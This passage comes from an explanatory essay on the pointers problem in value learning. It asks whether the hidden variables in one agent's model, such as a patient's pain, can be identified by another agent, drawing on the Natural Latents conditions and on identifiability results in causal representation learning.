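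But a hidden variable may not correspond to anything. Wentworth gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy. Making that person *think* the ghosts are happy would not give them what they want, and there are no ghosts to make happy. A helper that uses the person's model will predict badly, and one that uses a better model may find that the person's values are undefined in it. The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, the variables in one agent's model correspond to in the world or in another model.

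Wentworth thinks that some variables clearly correspond to something in the world. An alien with a very different world-model could still notice that trees form a repeating pattern, because it can learn about one tree by examining another. The causes and effects of pain pass this test, since learning how one burned patient behaves helps to predict how another will. But adding to the automaton model that someone *feels* pain doesn't improve its predictions, so a realist can't use this test alone to show that a variable for feeling corresponds to anything real.

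He can reply that the test finds some of the things our words refer to and needn't find them all. Ghosts are also a poor comparison, because most people who believe in them expect noises and cold draughts. The absence of those signs counts against ghosts, but no absence of that kind could count against the patient's pain.

### Which hidden variables the data can identify

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) makes parts of this problem mathematically precise. Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who agree about the probabilities of two observations but explain them with different hidden variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that she could work out the value of her variable from Bob's, whatever his is, as long as his variable fully explains the connection between the observations.

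Suppose the observations are a patient's groans overnight and her report to the doctor in the morning, and Alice's variable is pain. She has her guarantee if and only if two conditions hold:

- *Mediation.* Once we know whether the patient was in pain, her groans tell us nothing more about her report.
- *Redundancy.* The groans alone are enough to tell whether she was in pain, and so is the report alone.

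Redundancy is necessary because Bob might use the record of the groans as his hidden variable. That record trivially explains any connection between the groans and the report, so Alice must be able to infer the pain from it. The theorem holds approximately if its conditions do. For example, if two batches of 1,000 flips of the same coin nearly always agree about whether heads or tails is more common, then any variable that explains the connection between the batches will nearly determine which is more common.

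This is encouraging if the patient groans and complains, but discouraging if she suffers in silence, when an altruist might care about her most. If she never groans, nobody can infer her pain from the record of the night, and Bob may have an excellent model of both observations that contains nothing corresponding to her pain.

Researchers in causal representation learning, which tries to recover hidden causes from data, have found similar limits. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) notes that without further assumptions, infinitely many sets of hidden variables can reproduce the same data. For example, suppose pain and fear vary independently, each following a bell curve with the same spread, and every sign a patient gives is a weighted sum of the two. A model that replaces them with their sum and their difference will fit the data just as well, even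 though it has no variable for pain.

Extra information can help researchers choose between such models. *Towards Causal Representation Learning with Observable Sources as Auxiliaries* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) shows that observing some of the underlying causes directly helps, though the method recovers the rest only in groups. Interventions can help more. According to *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026), if all the relationships are linear, controlling each hidden variable once, so that its usual causes no longer affect it, is enough to identify the variables up to their scale. For the patient, that might mean one drug that fixes the level of pain and another that fixes the level of fear.

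Researchers can sometimes identify causes without such control if conditions vary enough. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) proves that sufficiently large changes in how the variables affect one another can reveal the whole network of causes, although a recovered variable may still be mixed with some of its own causes. The robot might recover a mixture of pain and inflammation. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) adds that changes across environments help only if the model restricts what can change, and the data do not supply that restriction.

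*A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) explains that in the simplest case, researchers can recover each hidden variable only up to its label and an invertible change of scale. One such change replaces a pain score *s* with 10 − *s*, so the robot might recover the variable without knowing whether high values meant agony or comfort. It could probably find out by watching which states patients try to escape. But the automaton model contains the same variable on the same scale and predicts the same attempts to escape, so these observations would not show whether the patients feel pain.
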